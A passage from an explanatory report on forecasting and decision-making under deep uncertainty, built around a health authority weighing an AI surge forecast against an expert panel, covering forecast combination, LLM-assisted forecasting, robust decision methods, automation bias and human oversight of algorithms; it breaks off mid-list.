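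In an experiment where participants predicted demand for 20 products, this habit raised prediction error by 20% to 61%. Showing people which inputs the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In another experiment, the researchers reduced error by 34% by steering people away from averaging and towards using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. The authority can easily apply the first remedy by attaching a list of inputs to every forecast, so that an official can see, for example, that care homes are missing and look into them.

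The textbook chapter *Human judgment* describes a method, used by some retailers, that requires even less from forecasters. They report only that a special event, such as a promotion, is coming, and an algorithm estimates its effect. The method worked surprisingly well in a large retail trial. But the algorithm needs data from earlier events of the same kind, and the authority has no record of care-home clusters.

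### Averaging the forecast with a panel's

Sometimes people contribute a complete judgement rather than a single fact. Suppose a panel of experts who have not seen the AI forecast put the chance of a surge at 25%. The plain average of 10% and 25% is 17.5%, which is above the threshold.

Another common rule averages the log-odds, ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]. These are −2.20 for the AI and −1.10 for the panel. Their average is −1.65, which converts back to a probability of 16.1%, below the threshold. The two rules therefore lead to opposite decisions from the same forecasts.

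The plain average is right if the official thinks one of the two sources has the correct probability and that each is equally likely to be the one. It also limits the effect of a source that is far too confident. A model fitted only to the nine outbreaks without a surge would give a 0% chance, and the log-odds average would then be 0% whatever the panel thought, while the plain average would be 12.5%.

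Averaging log-odds makes more sense if both sources have weighed the same evidence and each has misjudged its strength. If one source's odds are twice what they should be and the other's are half, the errors cancel exactly. Log-odds averaging also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. If a later report triples the odds for both sources, the log-odds average becomes 36.6% either way, while the plain average becomes 37.5% if each source updates first and 38.9% if the authority averages first.

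Neither rule is right if the panel already knows everything the AI does. If its members started from the same ten outbreaks and then allowed for the doctor's report, their 25% is already the updated forecast, and averaging it with 10% gives the report too little weight. Two sources can also agree on 25% for different reasons, one because of care homes and the other because of virus levels in waste water. If they share the 10% base rate and the two signals are independent, each signal triples the starting odds of 1 to 9, so together they raise the odds to 9 to 9, or 50%. Any average of the two forecasts would still be 25%. The official therefore needs the panel's reasons as well as its number.

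If those reasons don't show the official which rule fits, the wrong choice would still waste at most half a million on average, on these figures. Opening the hospital costs 10 million, while leaving it closed costs an average of 10.5 million at a probability of 17.5% and 9.7 million at 16.1%. The official can reduce the stakes further with actions that depend less on the exact probability.

The authority should still choose the rule and the weights before anyone sees the forecasts. The hospital opens if the panel's weight is above 44% with the plain average, or above about 54% with log-odds. Anyone who already knows both forecasts could pick a weight in that range to get the decision they want. Armstrong and Collopy recommend equal weights as the benchmark, especially when a series is very uncertain or unstable.

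Fixed rules also tend to be more accurate. Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor tested combinations of judgement and statistical forecasts on 68 monthly series in *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts* (1986). Averaging the forecasts was far more accurate than letting people combine them freely. According to Armstrong and Collopy, averaging cut the percentage error by about 7% compared with the typical single forecast. The gains were largest at short horizons and on easier series, so they may be smaller for a new infection.

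A weaker forecaster can still improve a stronger one. Tiwari and colleagues combined four language models with existing forecasts on 4,974 questions. The best model alone had a Brier score about 25% worse than the existing forecasts, but combining them improved the score by 3.35%. If *g* is the existing forecast, *f* the other one and *y* the outcome, the best combination is *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*), where

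*λ* = −*E*[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] / *E*[(*f* − *g*)²]

The weight *λ* is positive when the second source tends to be higher than the first in cases where the first is too low. It is zero when the differences between the two are unrelated to the first source's errors, no matter how accurate the second source is in general.

Estimating *λ* requires a long record. The method that Tiwari and colleagues tested leaves the existing forecast unchanged until it has 150 resolved questions, so an authority facing its first outbreak of a disease can't learn the weights this way. Combining human and model forecasts also doesn't always help. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) found that, in a tournament on the prospects of new ventures, pairing the best human with the best language model did no better than that model alone.

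### Running the panel

In an open discussion such as a premortem, the most senior person's view can crowd out the others. Structured methods are meant to let experts share information without pressure to defer to that person.

In the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s, the experts stay anonymous to one another:

1. Each expert sends a facilitator an estimate with reasons.
2. The facilitator returns a summary of all the estimates and reasons, without names.
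3. Each expert revises privately.
4. After two or three rounds, the facilitator takes the average or median of the last estimates.

A review by Rowe and Wright (1999) found that Delphi beat ordinary group discussion in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. It beat a simple average of separate estimates in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. The chapter *Human judgment*, however, calls Delphi's benefits over simple averaging unclear and suggests that forecasters skip the consensus meeting. Delphi is more likely to be worth using when experts know different facts, such as when one has visited the care homes and another has studied the virus.

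The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) keeps the private estimates but adds open discussion. To estimate a probability, each expert researches the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, in that order, so that they consider low and high values before settling on a number. The group then sees all the answers and discusses them. The facilitator looks for different readings of the question and for evidence that only some members have, but doesn't push for agreement. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these. When researchers used the protocol in a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the 2010s, second estimates were generally more accurate than first ones.

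Roger Cooke's method, often called the classical model, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions whose answers only the analyst knows, such as how many patients a region admitted in a particular week of an earlier epidemic. For each question, experts give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. The analyst scores how well the true answers fit these ranges and how narrow the ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight. An expert whose 90% ranges contain only five of ten answers gets almost no weight, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 tries.

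Colson and Cooke (2017) compared these weights with equal weights in 33 studies. The weighted combination did better in all but one study when they scored it on the questions used to set the weights, but its advantage was smaller on questions they had held back. For a new infection, the test questions have to come from older diseases, and an expert who knows influenza statistics well may be no better than colleagues at judging a new virus.

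The authority also has to decide how to include the AI forecast. If five experts average 25% and the AI forecast is 10%, counting the AI as a sixth panel member gives an average of 22.5%, while giving the AI forecast and the panel's average equal weight gives 17.5%. If the experts see the AI forecast during their discussion, their second estimates already reflect it, and the official should not average it in again. The cleanest arrangement is to collect the panel's final estimates before showing them the AI forecast, then combine the two by the rule chosen in advance.

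### What AI help does to human forecasters

Many experts will have consulted a chatbot before they join the panel. The largest experiment on this, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024), is from November 2023, so it used older models. In it, 991 people forecast six quantities, such as a stock index and the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo assistant instructed to follow good forecasting practice. Another had a "noisy" version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

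The good assistant reduced people's average error by 24% and the noisy one by 28%. The noisy assistant did better because of one question about Bitcoin's computing power, which many participants seem to have misunderstood. Without that question, the reductions were 41% for the good assistant and 29% for the noisy one. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it can't measure how much an assistant helps compared with working alone. Less skilled forecasters showed no sign of gaining more than others.

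The assistants had a mixed effect on the group's combined forecast. With all six questions included, neither assistant made the median forecast less accurate. Leaving out the Bitcoin question, the median's error was 0.11 with the good assistant, 0.15 in the control group and 0.28 with the noisy assistant. So the noisy assistant made the group's forecast less accurate even though it improved the typical individual's. This would be expected if it pulled wild guesses closer to the truth but pulled everyone in the same wrong direction. However, the researchers did this analysis after seeing the data.

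Consulting several chatbots may not restore the lost variety. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. With that correlation, averaging three equally accurate models reduces the typical error by only 8%. Some of the correlation is unavoidable because all three forecasts for a question are measured against the same outcome. If an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecast will have been too low.

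Spiro also looked for signs that ChatGPT had influenced forecasters on Metaculus, using 179 questions that were open before and after its launch. The forecasts did not become less varied, and any movement towards the language models' answers was no greater than their movement towards the truth would explain. But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. The "after" forecasts also came from soon after February 2023, when few people had much practice with chatbots, so the result is weak evidence about panels in 2026.

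*The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) reports that forecasts improved when three different leading models reviewed each other's work, but not when the reviewers were copies of one model. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, adds that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can help a group more than a stronger one that repeats what the group already has. An expert who has not used a chatbot may therefore be valuable to a panel even if colleagues with AI help are individually more accurate.

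How people use the assistant may matter as well. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a pilot in which 77 people forecast events on the prediction market Polymarket. She sorted those with AI help by how they had used it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% would earn 25:

| Group | People | Score |
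|---|---|---|
| No AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| Mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used the AI to check a prior guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| Reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| AI alone, average of four models | – | 5.5 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

The third row is only weak evidence against the procedure above, which starts with the person's own estimate, because those nine people tended to use the AI to support their guess rather than to challenge it. The groups are also very small, and Ming formed them after the fact, so the people in them may have differed in other ways. Contrary to the paper's claim, the best group did not quite match the market. The pilot is at most a reason to ask the AI for facts and arguments against one's estimate, instead of asking whether the estimate looks right.

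When the aim is only to combine two finished forecasts, averaging them may work better than having one forecaster revise after seeing the other's forecast. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* (2024), GPT-4 and Claude 2 became 17% to 28% more accurate when they revised their forecasts after seeing the median human forecast, but averaging the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still.

### Using a language model to supply a prior

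A language model can also contribute before anyone makes a forecast, by supplying a prior. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is a distribution that expresses what an analyst believes about a quantity before seeing the data. For the rate of surges, it can take the form of imaginary past cases. If the prior is worth *m* outbreaks with a surge rate of *r*, and the real record has *s* surges in *n* outbreaks, the estimate is

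(*rm* + *s*) / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose a language model trained on many texts about respiratory infections gives a rate of 30%. If the analyst treats that figure as worth ten outbreaks, the combined estimate is (3 + 1)/20, or 20%, and the hospital opens. If the analyst treats it as worth only two, the combined estimate is (0.6 + 1)/12, or 13.3%, and the hospital stays closed. With data from a thousand real outbreaks, the choice between these two weights would hardly affect the estimate.

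Some evidence suggests that such priors help when data are scarce. *AutoElicit* (Capstick and colleagues, 2024) asked language models to act as experts, worded the request in many ways, and combined the answers into a prior for a predictive model. With few examples, this prior gave better results than one containing almost no information on a variety of tasks, including predicting urinary tract infections. Researchers have since tried the idea on patient survival, for instance in *Large Language Model-Derived Priors Can Improve Bayesian Survival Analyses* (2025), which concerns an aggressive brain cancer.

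It is hard to know how much confidence to place in the model's suggestion. Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, asked models for both cautious and more confident priors, and the confident ones were often worse. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) proposes keeping the model's central value but using the data to set the width of the prior around it. It also considers a robust mixture, which combines the model's prior with a broader one so that surprising data can outweigh the model's suggestion. Ten outbreaks with one surge provide very little data for setting the width. The analyst can instead try several values of *m*, the number of outbreaks the model's opinion is worth, and tell the official at which value the decision changes. Here, the hospital opens if *m* is greater than 5.

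Double counting is a risk here too. The language model has probably read about some of the ten outbreaks. If it suggests a rate of 10% because of them and the analyst counts that as ten more outbreaks, the estimate stays at 10% but appears to rest on twenty. Telling the model to disregard those outbreaks is unlikely to solve this, because Li and colleagues found that models keep using much of what they are told to ignore. An epidemiologist can also supply a prior, and the analyst can at least ask which outbreaks it came from.

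## Choosing an action when no forecast is reliable

After the adjustments, the authority may still have two estimates of the chance of a surge, 10% from the model and 25% from the panel, and be unable to tell which is closer. This is deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities. The disagreement matters because the estimates lie on either side of the 16.7% threshold for opening the hospital. But that threshold comes from comparing only two actions, opening the hospital now and never opening it, and considering a third action can make the disagreement unimportant.

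### Paying to decide later

Suppose the site's owner will hold it for the authority for 2 million. The authority can still open the hospital later for 10 million, and will do so if a chosen signal appears, such as a set level of virus in waste water. The signal appears before 80% of surges, early enough to prevent the whole loss. It also appears in 10% of cases where no surge follows.

If a surge is coming, reserving the site costs 2 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 22 million on average. If no surge is coming, it costs 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 million. With *p* as the chance of a surge, the expected cost is therefore 3 + 19*p*, compared with 60*p* for doing nothing and 10 for opening now. In millions:

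| | Surge | No surge | Average at 10% | Average at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Reserve the site | 22 | 3 | 4.9 | 7.75 |
| Do nothing | 60 | 0 | 6 | 15 |

Reserving is the cheapest of the three options when *p* is between about 7% and 37%. An official who believes the model and an expert who believes the panel can both support it without either having to persuade the other. Reserving saves the most, about 3.8 million, when *p* is at the original threshold of 16.7%.

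This option could not have come from the forecast, which did not cover whether the owner would hold the site, so someone had to ask. Finding a better action may be the most useful thing a person can do when there is too little data to improve the probability estimate.

Reserving shifts the argument from the chance of a surge to the quality of the signal. But if the signal catches only 50% of surges, reserving is cheapest only when the chance of a surge is between about 12% and 21%. Someone who puts the chance at 10% should then do nothing, and someone who puts it at 25% should open now, so the authority again has to decide how likely a surge is. The ten past outbreaks include just one surge, so they can't show that any signal catches 80%. The authority can't add to the number of past outbreaks, but it can improve a signal, for instance by sampling waste water at more sites.

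It should also expect false alarms. If the true chance of a surge is 10%, the signal will appear in 17% of cases, and no surge will follow in slightly more than half of those.

### When waiting is the worst choice

The calculation assumes that a hospital opened later works as well as one opened now, which may not be true in a fast outbreak. If half of the loss occurs before the late hospital is ready, the expected cost of reserving rises to 3 + 43*p*. Either opening now or doing nothing is then cheaper than reserving at every value of *p*. At 16.7%, for example, reserving costs about 10.2 million, while opening now and doing nothing each cost 10 million.

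The remedy is to use the waiting time to shorten the delay. Suppose spending another 1 million on training staff and storing equipment allows a late opening to prevent 80% of the loss. Reserving is again the cheapest action, but only for probabilities between about 13% and 21%, so the 10% and 25% estimates again lead to different decisions.

The authority can also gain time. If the region has 600 free beds and postpones planned operations to free 150 more, it gains just over two days when patient numbers double every week. Slowing the spread through restrictions gains more time. A region with 150 patients reaches 600 in two weeks if numbers double every week, and in four weeks if they double every two weeks. Restrictions also have drawbacks, and an epidemiologist would have to judge how much they slow this infection.

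### Minimax regret

Some decision rules do without the chance of a surge altogether. Regret is the difference between what an action costs and what the best action would have cost, given what happened. Under minimax regret, a rule associated with the statistician Leonard Savage, the authority chooses the action whose greatest regret is smallest:

| | Regret if a surge comes | Regret if not | Greatest regret |
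|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Reserve the site | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| Do nothing | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The authority should open now under this rule. This result differs from the expected-cost result because the rule ignores how likely a surge is. The authority should still open under this rule if the chance of a surge were one in a thousand, even though opening would then cost 10 million to avoid an average loss of 60,000.

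Each rule has a requirement that the authority may be unable to meet. Expected cost requires a reliable probability and an authority that cares only about averages. Minimax regret requires a willingness to pay for protection however unlikely the harm is, and a complete list of actions. Suppose the authority could also let the site for a trade fair, gaining 5 million if no surge comes and losing 70 million if one does. The fair's greatest regret is 60 million, so the authority would never choose it. But adding the fair to the list raises the regret for opening to 15 million, because the authority would have missed the fair's income. The rule then favours reserving.

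The regret of 12 million for reserving also depends on a probability, the signal's 80% success rate. If the authority doesn't trust that figure either, the worst case is that it pays for the site, misses the surge and loses 62 million. Reserving then has a regret of 52 million, which is higher than the regret of doing nothing.

A compromise is to apply the rule to a range of probabilities. If everyone accepts that *p* is between 5% and 40%, reserving never costs more than 1 million above the best action for the true value of *p*. Opening now can cost 7 million more than the best action, and doing nothing can cost 14 million more. Even if the range starts at zero, reserving has a lower maximum regret than opening now unless the authority includes probabilities above 89%. The rule therefore favoured opening now only because it covered cases where a surge was nearly certain.

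Caution also costs money, which is easier to see over many decisions. If the true chance is 10%, an authority that opens a hospital in each of 20 outbreaks spends 200 million. Over the same 20 outbreaks, doing nothing would cost 120 million on average, and reserving would cost 98 million. An authority facing a single outbreak may reasonably pay extra to avoid a disaster, particularly if people would die, but it should know how much extra it is paying.

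### Robust decision making

Real problems often involve dozens of uncertain quantities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making (RDM) for them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. A robust strategy does well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. The work has five steps:

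1. The people involved agree on their goals, the possible actions, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them.
2. Analysts run each strategy through the model in hundreds or thousands of different futures.
3. They use an algorithm to find the conditions that best separate the futures in which a strategy fails from those in which it succeeds.
4. Decision-makers compare the strategies and consider how likely the failure conditions would have to be before another strategy became better.
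5. They improve the strategies, often by adding later actions and the signs that would trigger them, and test them again.

In the hospital case, the third step might show that reserving fails when the signal detects fewer than about 60% of surges, or when about half the loss occurs before a late opening. The authority could then spend its remaining time on those two questions instead of arguing about 10% and 25%.

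*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Groves, Molina-Perez and colleagues, 2019) describes how the method was used in the Colorado River Basin, where seven American states worked together to reduce the risk of water shortages. Analysts found the best set of measures for each of many possible futures and noted which measures appeared in most of the sets. The plan could begin with those and keep the others in reserve until conditions required them. This gave the states a basis for choosing early measures without agreeing on a forecast of the river's flow. The example doesn't show that the states will have fewer shortages than under an ordinary plan.

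An early climate study by Robalino and Lempert (2000) has a clearer result, but only in a model. They compared a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. Their model had 30 uncertain inputs, and they searched for the most varied futures that still matched the economic record from 1950 to 2000. They found 1,611, whose emissions in the middle of this century differed by as much as a factor of ten. Using both policies was robust across a wide range of futures and also did best under minimax regret. RDM's developers call for more evaluation of how well the method works in practice.

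### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method that gives more attention to the order of decisions. Planners first define success and list the main uncertainties. They then look for the conditions under which the present policy would stop meeting its goals, called an adaptation tipping point, and use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arise. They do the same for every further action that might be needed.

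Next, planners arrange the actions into sequences called pathways, often drawn like a metro map. They compare the pathways' costs and check whether an early action would rule out a later one. The plan specifies what to do now, how to keep later options available, and which observations should trigger each later step. They then carry out the first actions and monitor conditions.

For the hospital authority, the building blocks of a pathway might be:

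| Action | Enough for | Time to set up |
|---|---|---|
| Use existing free beds | 600 patients | None |
| Postpone planned operations | 750 patients | 3 days |
| Open the temporary hospital | 1,150 patients | 2 weeks |

To have the temporary hospital ready for the 750th patient, the authority must start work when it has about 188 patients if numbers double every week, or 375 if they double every two weeks. The authority therefore has to watch the growth rate as well as the number of patients.

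The approach grew out of a problem in the Netherlands, where planners had to update every plan based on the old national climate scenarios when new ones appeared in 2006. Tipping points are less sensitive to such revisions. If a sea wall can cope with a rise of one metre, a new scenario changes the projected date of that rise but not the wall's limit. The Dutch Delta Programme, which plans the country's flood protection, adopted the method and helped develop it.

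Its adoption shows that a government can plan this way, but the floods the programme guards against are too rare for anyone to learn soon whether the plans are better. Planners also can't rely on such rare events to tell them when to take the next step, so they may need to monitor something that reveals a trend earlier. They usually have years to respond to changes in sea level, but a health authority may have only days to respond to an outbreak and would need to agree on the later steps before they were needed.

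### Using AI to write and search scenarios

People still decide which futures to test in robust decision making (RDM). *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists among the criticisms of RDM its reliance on rules of thumb for picking "plausible" scenarios. RDM's defenders can reply that its algorithm finds the conditions under which a plan fails in a way others can reproduce, which is harder when experts write four or five stories in a workshop. But like any sensitivity analysis, the algorithm is limited to the factors someone put into the model. Researchers have begun to use AI to widen that search.

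*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes planning software that needs no probabilities. An analyst lists the possible events, what each one requires and what it changes. The software then finds every combination of outcomes that a short chain of events can produce and writes out one chain for each combination.

The researchers tested the software by starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events. For six countries, which form 15 pairs, it produced eight scenarios that together put five pairs at war. By the start of 2026, three of those five pairs had exchanged attacks (Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States), and none of the other 12 pairs had. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2% of the time. However, the researchers published the test in 2026 and could choose the countries and write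 the rules knowing what had happened, so it is much weaker evidence than a forecast made in 2021.

A second test, on shipping, shows more clearly where the method fails. The scenarios for the Suez Canal included ships diverting around Africa, as they began to do in December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. The scenarios did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, when Tesla, Volvo, Suzuki and Michelin stopped production at European plants because parts or materials were late. In the model, a stoppage required a longer chain of events than the limit allowed, but raising the limit from five events to seven produced no new outcomes. For the Panama Canal, the scenarios included a diversion but not the use of railways to carry the cargo, because nobody had put railways in the model. An official reviewing a set of scenarios should therefore ask people who run ports, wards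 or factories what is missing from the list of events.

A language model can also draw up the list. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) had one model play five experts on Germany's energy transition. The simulated experts chose 15 factors, such as public acceptance and the role of hydrogen, and scored how each affected the others. A separate program ran 10,000 simulations with random shocks, and a second simulated panel picked a preferred path. A reviewer can trace any score to its stated reason in the full transcript, which is more than 250,000 words long. But five experts played by one model are likely to share its blind spots. The paper had not been peer reviewed, and Ross and Ross caution that the shocks disturb the relationships the panel described but do not represent a complete break from them.

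Some evidence suggests that AI-written scenarios lack variety. *Echoes in AI* (2025) found that stories by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 repeated many of the same plot elements, while human stories often contained elements that the models rarely or never produced. That study tested older models on fiction. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers rated AI-written scenarios about the risks of AI at work 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility but only 2.96 for originality. Plausible scenarios help check a plan against familiar dangers, but for an unprecedented event the authority also needs some that seem odd at first. It could ask staff to write their own scenarios before they read the AI's.

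Another approach is to search directly for a worse case. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) did this for the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, using NeuralGCM, a climate model that combines physics with machine learning. The researchers calculated how small changes in the starting weather would affect the later heat, adjusted the starting weather step by step to make the heatwave worse, and reached a version nearly 3.7°C more intense. Emergency planners can test hospitals and power grids against this version, but they can't use it to estimate how likely such a heatwave is, and it comes from one model and one event.

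Language models can also help build the model that RDM needs. In *Generative AI-assisted Participatory Modeling in Socio-Environmental Planning under Deep Uncertainty* (2026), Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues used ChatGPT to turn plain descriptions of two hypothetical problems into working programs. The results were acceptable after a few rounds of human correction. One problem was a standard test case whose published code may have been in ChatGPT's training data, so the researchers chose the other partly to guard against that.

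The most practical results come from work with emergency planners. For *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?*, Li, Das and Shirado (2025) spent more than a year with planners at a university, building a simulation of a crowded graduation ceremony attended by 13,000 language-model agents. The planners used it to improve volunteer training and evacuation procedures, not to predict how an evacuation would go. They took it seriously only after checking it against situations they knew. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) let five preparedness professionals change announcements, exits and threats while a similar simulation ran. The participants found weaknesses in their plans that they had not recognised. Neither study shows that a real evacuation would go better, but a planner can confirm a blocked exit or a confusing announcement without trusting the rest of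 the simulation.

### Whether these methods really avoid probabilities

Lempert argues that seeking predictions can be counterproductive under deep uncertainty. People may spend time disputing a forecast instead of improving the plan, and opponents can attack a sound plan by casting doubt on the forecast behind it.

People who favour using probabilities reply that every choice implies one. Opening now has the lowest expected cost only if the chance of a surge is above 37%, so an authority that opens now to minimise regret is acting as if the chance were that high, even if none of its members would defend the figure. Another rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, weights each action's best and worst results by a degree of optimism. In the hospital case, giving the better result a weight of 90% is the same calculation as giving a surge a 10% chance.

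The choice of which futures to test can also introduce assumptions about probability. Analysts who test a plan only against chances of 5% to 40% for some event have ruled out a 60% chance without saying so. If they report that the plan works in 90% of their scenarios, that figure depends on how many scenarios of each kind they wrote, and readers may easily mistake it for a 90% chance of success.

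RDM's users have a good answer to part of this. They can include probabilities as a range after testing the strategies, so people have to agree on much less. To reserve the site, the official and the panel only need to agree that the chance of a surge is between 7% and 37% and that the signal is good enough. But if half the loss would occur before a late hospital could open, reserving is no longer worthwhile, and the choice is again between opening now and doing nothing. The authority then has to decide whether it believes the chance is above 16.7%, even if it considers the uncertainty deep.

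## Giving reviewers the authority and means to override

An official who thinks the chance of a surge is above 16.7% can act on that view only if the organisation allows it. They need time to examine the forecast, the power to spend 10 million, and some protection if the hospital then stands empty. Many rules require only that a person approve what a model recommends, and experiments show that people in that position often let errors through.

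### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, affects experts as well as beginners. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

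Language models can have a similar effect. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and this group scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other half. Training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to protect them from the errors. The trial had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

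Sources can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin diseases, then saw an AI system's answer with its citations and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. When the physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the system, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and physicians who found an answer persuasive may also have been more inclined to think its citations supported it. Still, a language-model forecaster that cites 200 sources will nearly always include some that seem to support its number.

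Other studies find less deference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. They changed their answer to match the AI's in only 67 of 560 assessments, although 38 of those changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such mistakes more common, but it made them more severe. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a classifier could not distinguish clinical notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. This suggests that the physicians were not copying the chatbot's assessments, but it could also mean that the chatbot had little influence of any kind.

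The health authority should worry most about what happens without feedback. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed tricky questions about science and probability with a language model that researchers had told to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model that had always been right later persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. When they did not learn the answers, the figures were 38% for the model that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong. People got only 47% of these two-option questions right in an earlier test, so they had good reason to want advice. The official is in much the same position with a new infection, and will learn the outcome only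 months after deciding.

Warnings can help reviewers judge a model's recommendations. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group that saw neither. The ratings came from three language models of different families, but for an unprecedented event, all three might make the same mistake and rate a wrong forecast green. Explanations look less promising. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which visual explanations did not remove the harm from biased AI recommendations.

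### Rejecting a model after it errs

People can also trust a model too little. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people punish an algorithm for mistakes they would forgive in a person, as *Human aversion?* (2025) recounts. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people may reject an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate and that rejecting it will cost them money, and the tendency is often stronger among experts. But in other settings, people prefer an algorithm's advice to the same advice from a person.

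With today's chatbots, too much trust at the start seems the more likely problem. Jones and colleagues found that people relied on them heavily at first and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of errors. In their fourth experiment, participants followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

A single conspicuous failure can reverse this. Suppose the model gave a neighbouring region a 10% chance of a surge and the surge came. If the official had been 90% sure that the model's 10% forecasts were sound, and thought there was a 10% chance that such events really happen 30% of the time, then by Bayes' rule the official should now be 75% sure that the forecasts are sound. That drop justifies checking the next forecast more closely, but it is not a good reason to stop using the model.

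### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents and found three approaches. Some policies restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as the European Union's data protection law does. Others require that officials be free to override the algorithm. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, in which people understand the algorithm and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

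Green argues that none of these approaches is well supported by evidence. An agency can satisfy the first by having someone approve each decision without scrutiny. Freedom to override helps little if people override badly, and explanations can increase trust in wrong recommendations. London police who had to check matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they actually were.

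Green also argues that requiring human oversight lets agencies adopt systems they would otherwise have to improve or reject, on the assurance that a person will catch the errors. When such a system causes harm, the blame falls on the front-line worker who approved the decision rather than on the leaders who chose the system. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), the court allowed judges to consult a program that scores the risk of reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that if a score may only inform decisions that judges would have reached anyway, there is no reason to use it.

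Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and then submit the justification for public approval. This works for a tool that a court will use thousands of times. Nobody can produce such evidence for forecasts of a new infection, so a strict version of the rule would require the authority to decide without the model. There is no evidence that officials do better without one.

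The authority can still meet part of the demand by writing down, before an outbreak, what the model is for and what would disqualify it. It can also run drills, as the physicians' trials did, in which officials review forecasts, some with planted errors, for invented outbreaks. If most officials miss a wrong bed count in a drill, the authority shouldn't count on them to notice one in a real outbreak.

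### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, accept much of the criticism but note that operators do sometimes catch a machine's errors. They argue that a reviewer can reduce risk reliably only under four conditions, which are easy to apply to the hospital case:

- **Causal power.** The reviewer can change the outcome. An official who may write a dissenting memo but can't release the 10 million doesn't have this power.
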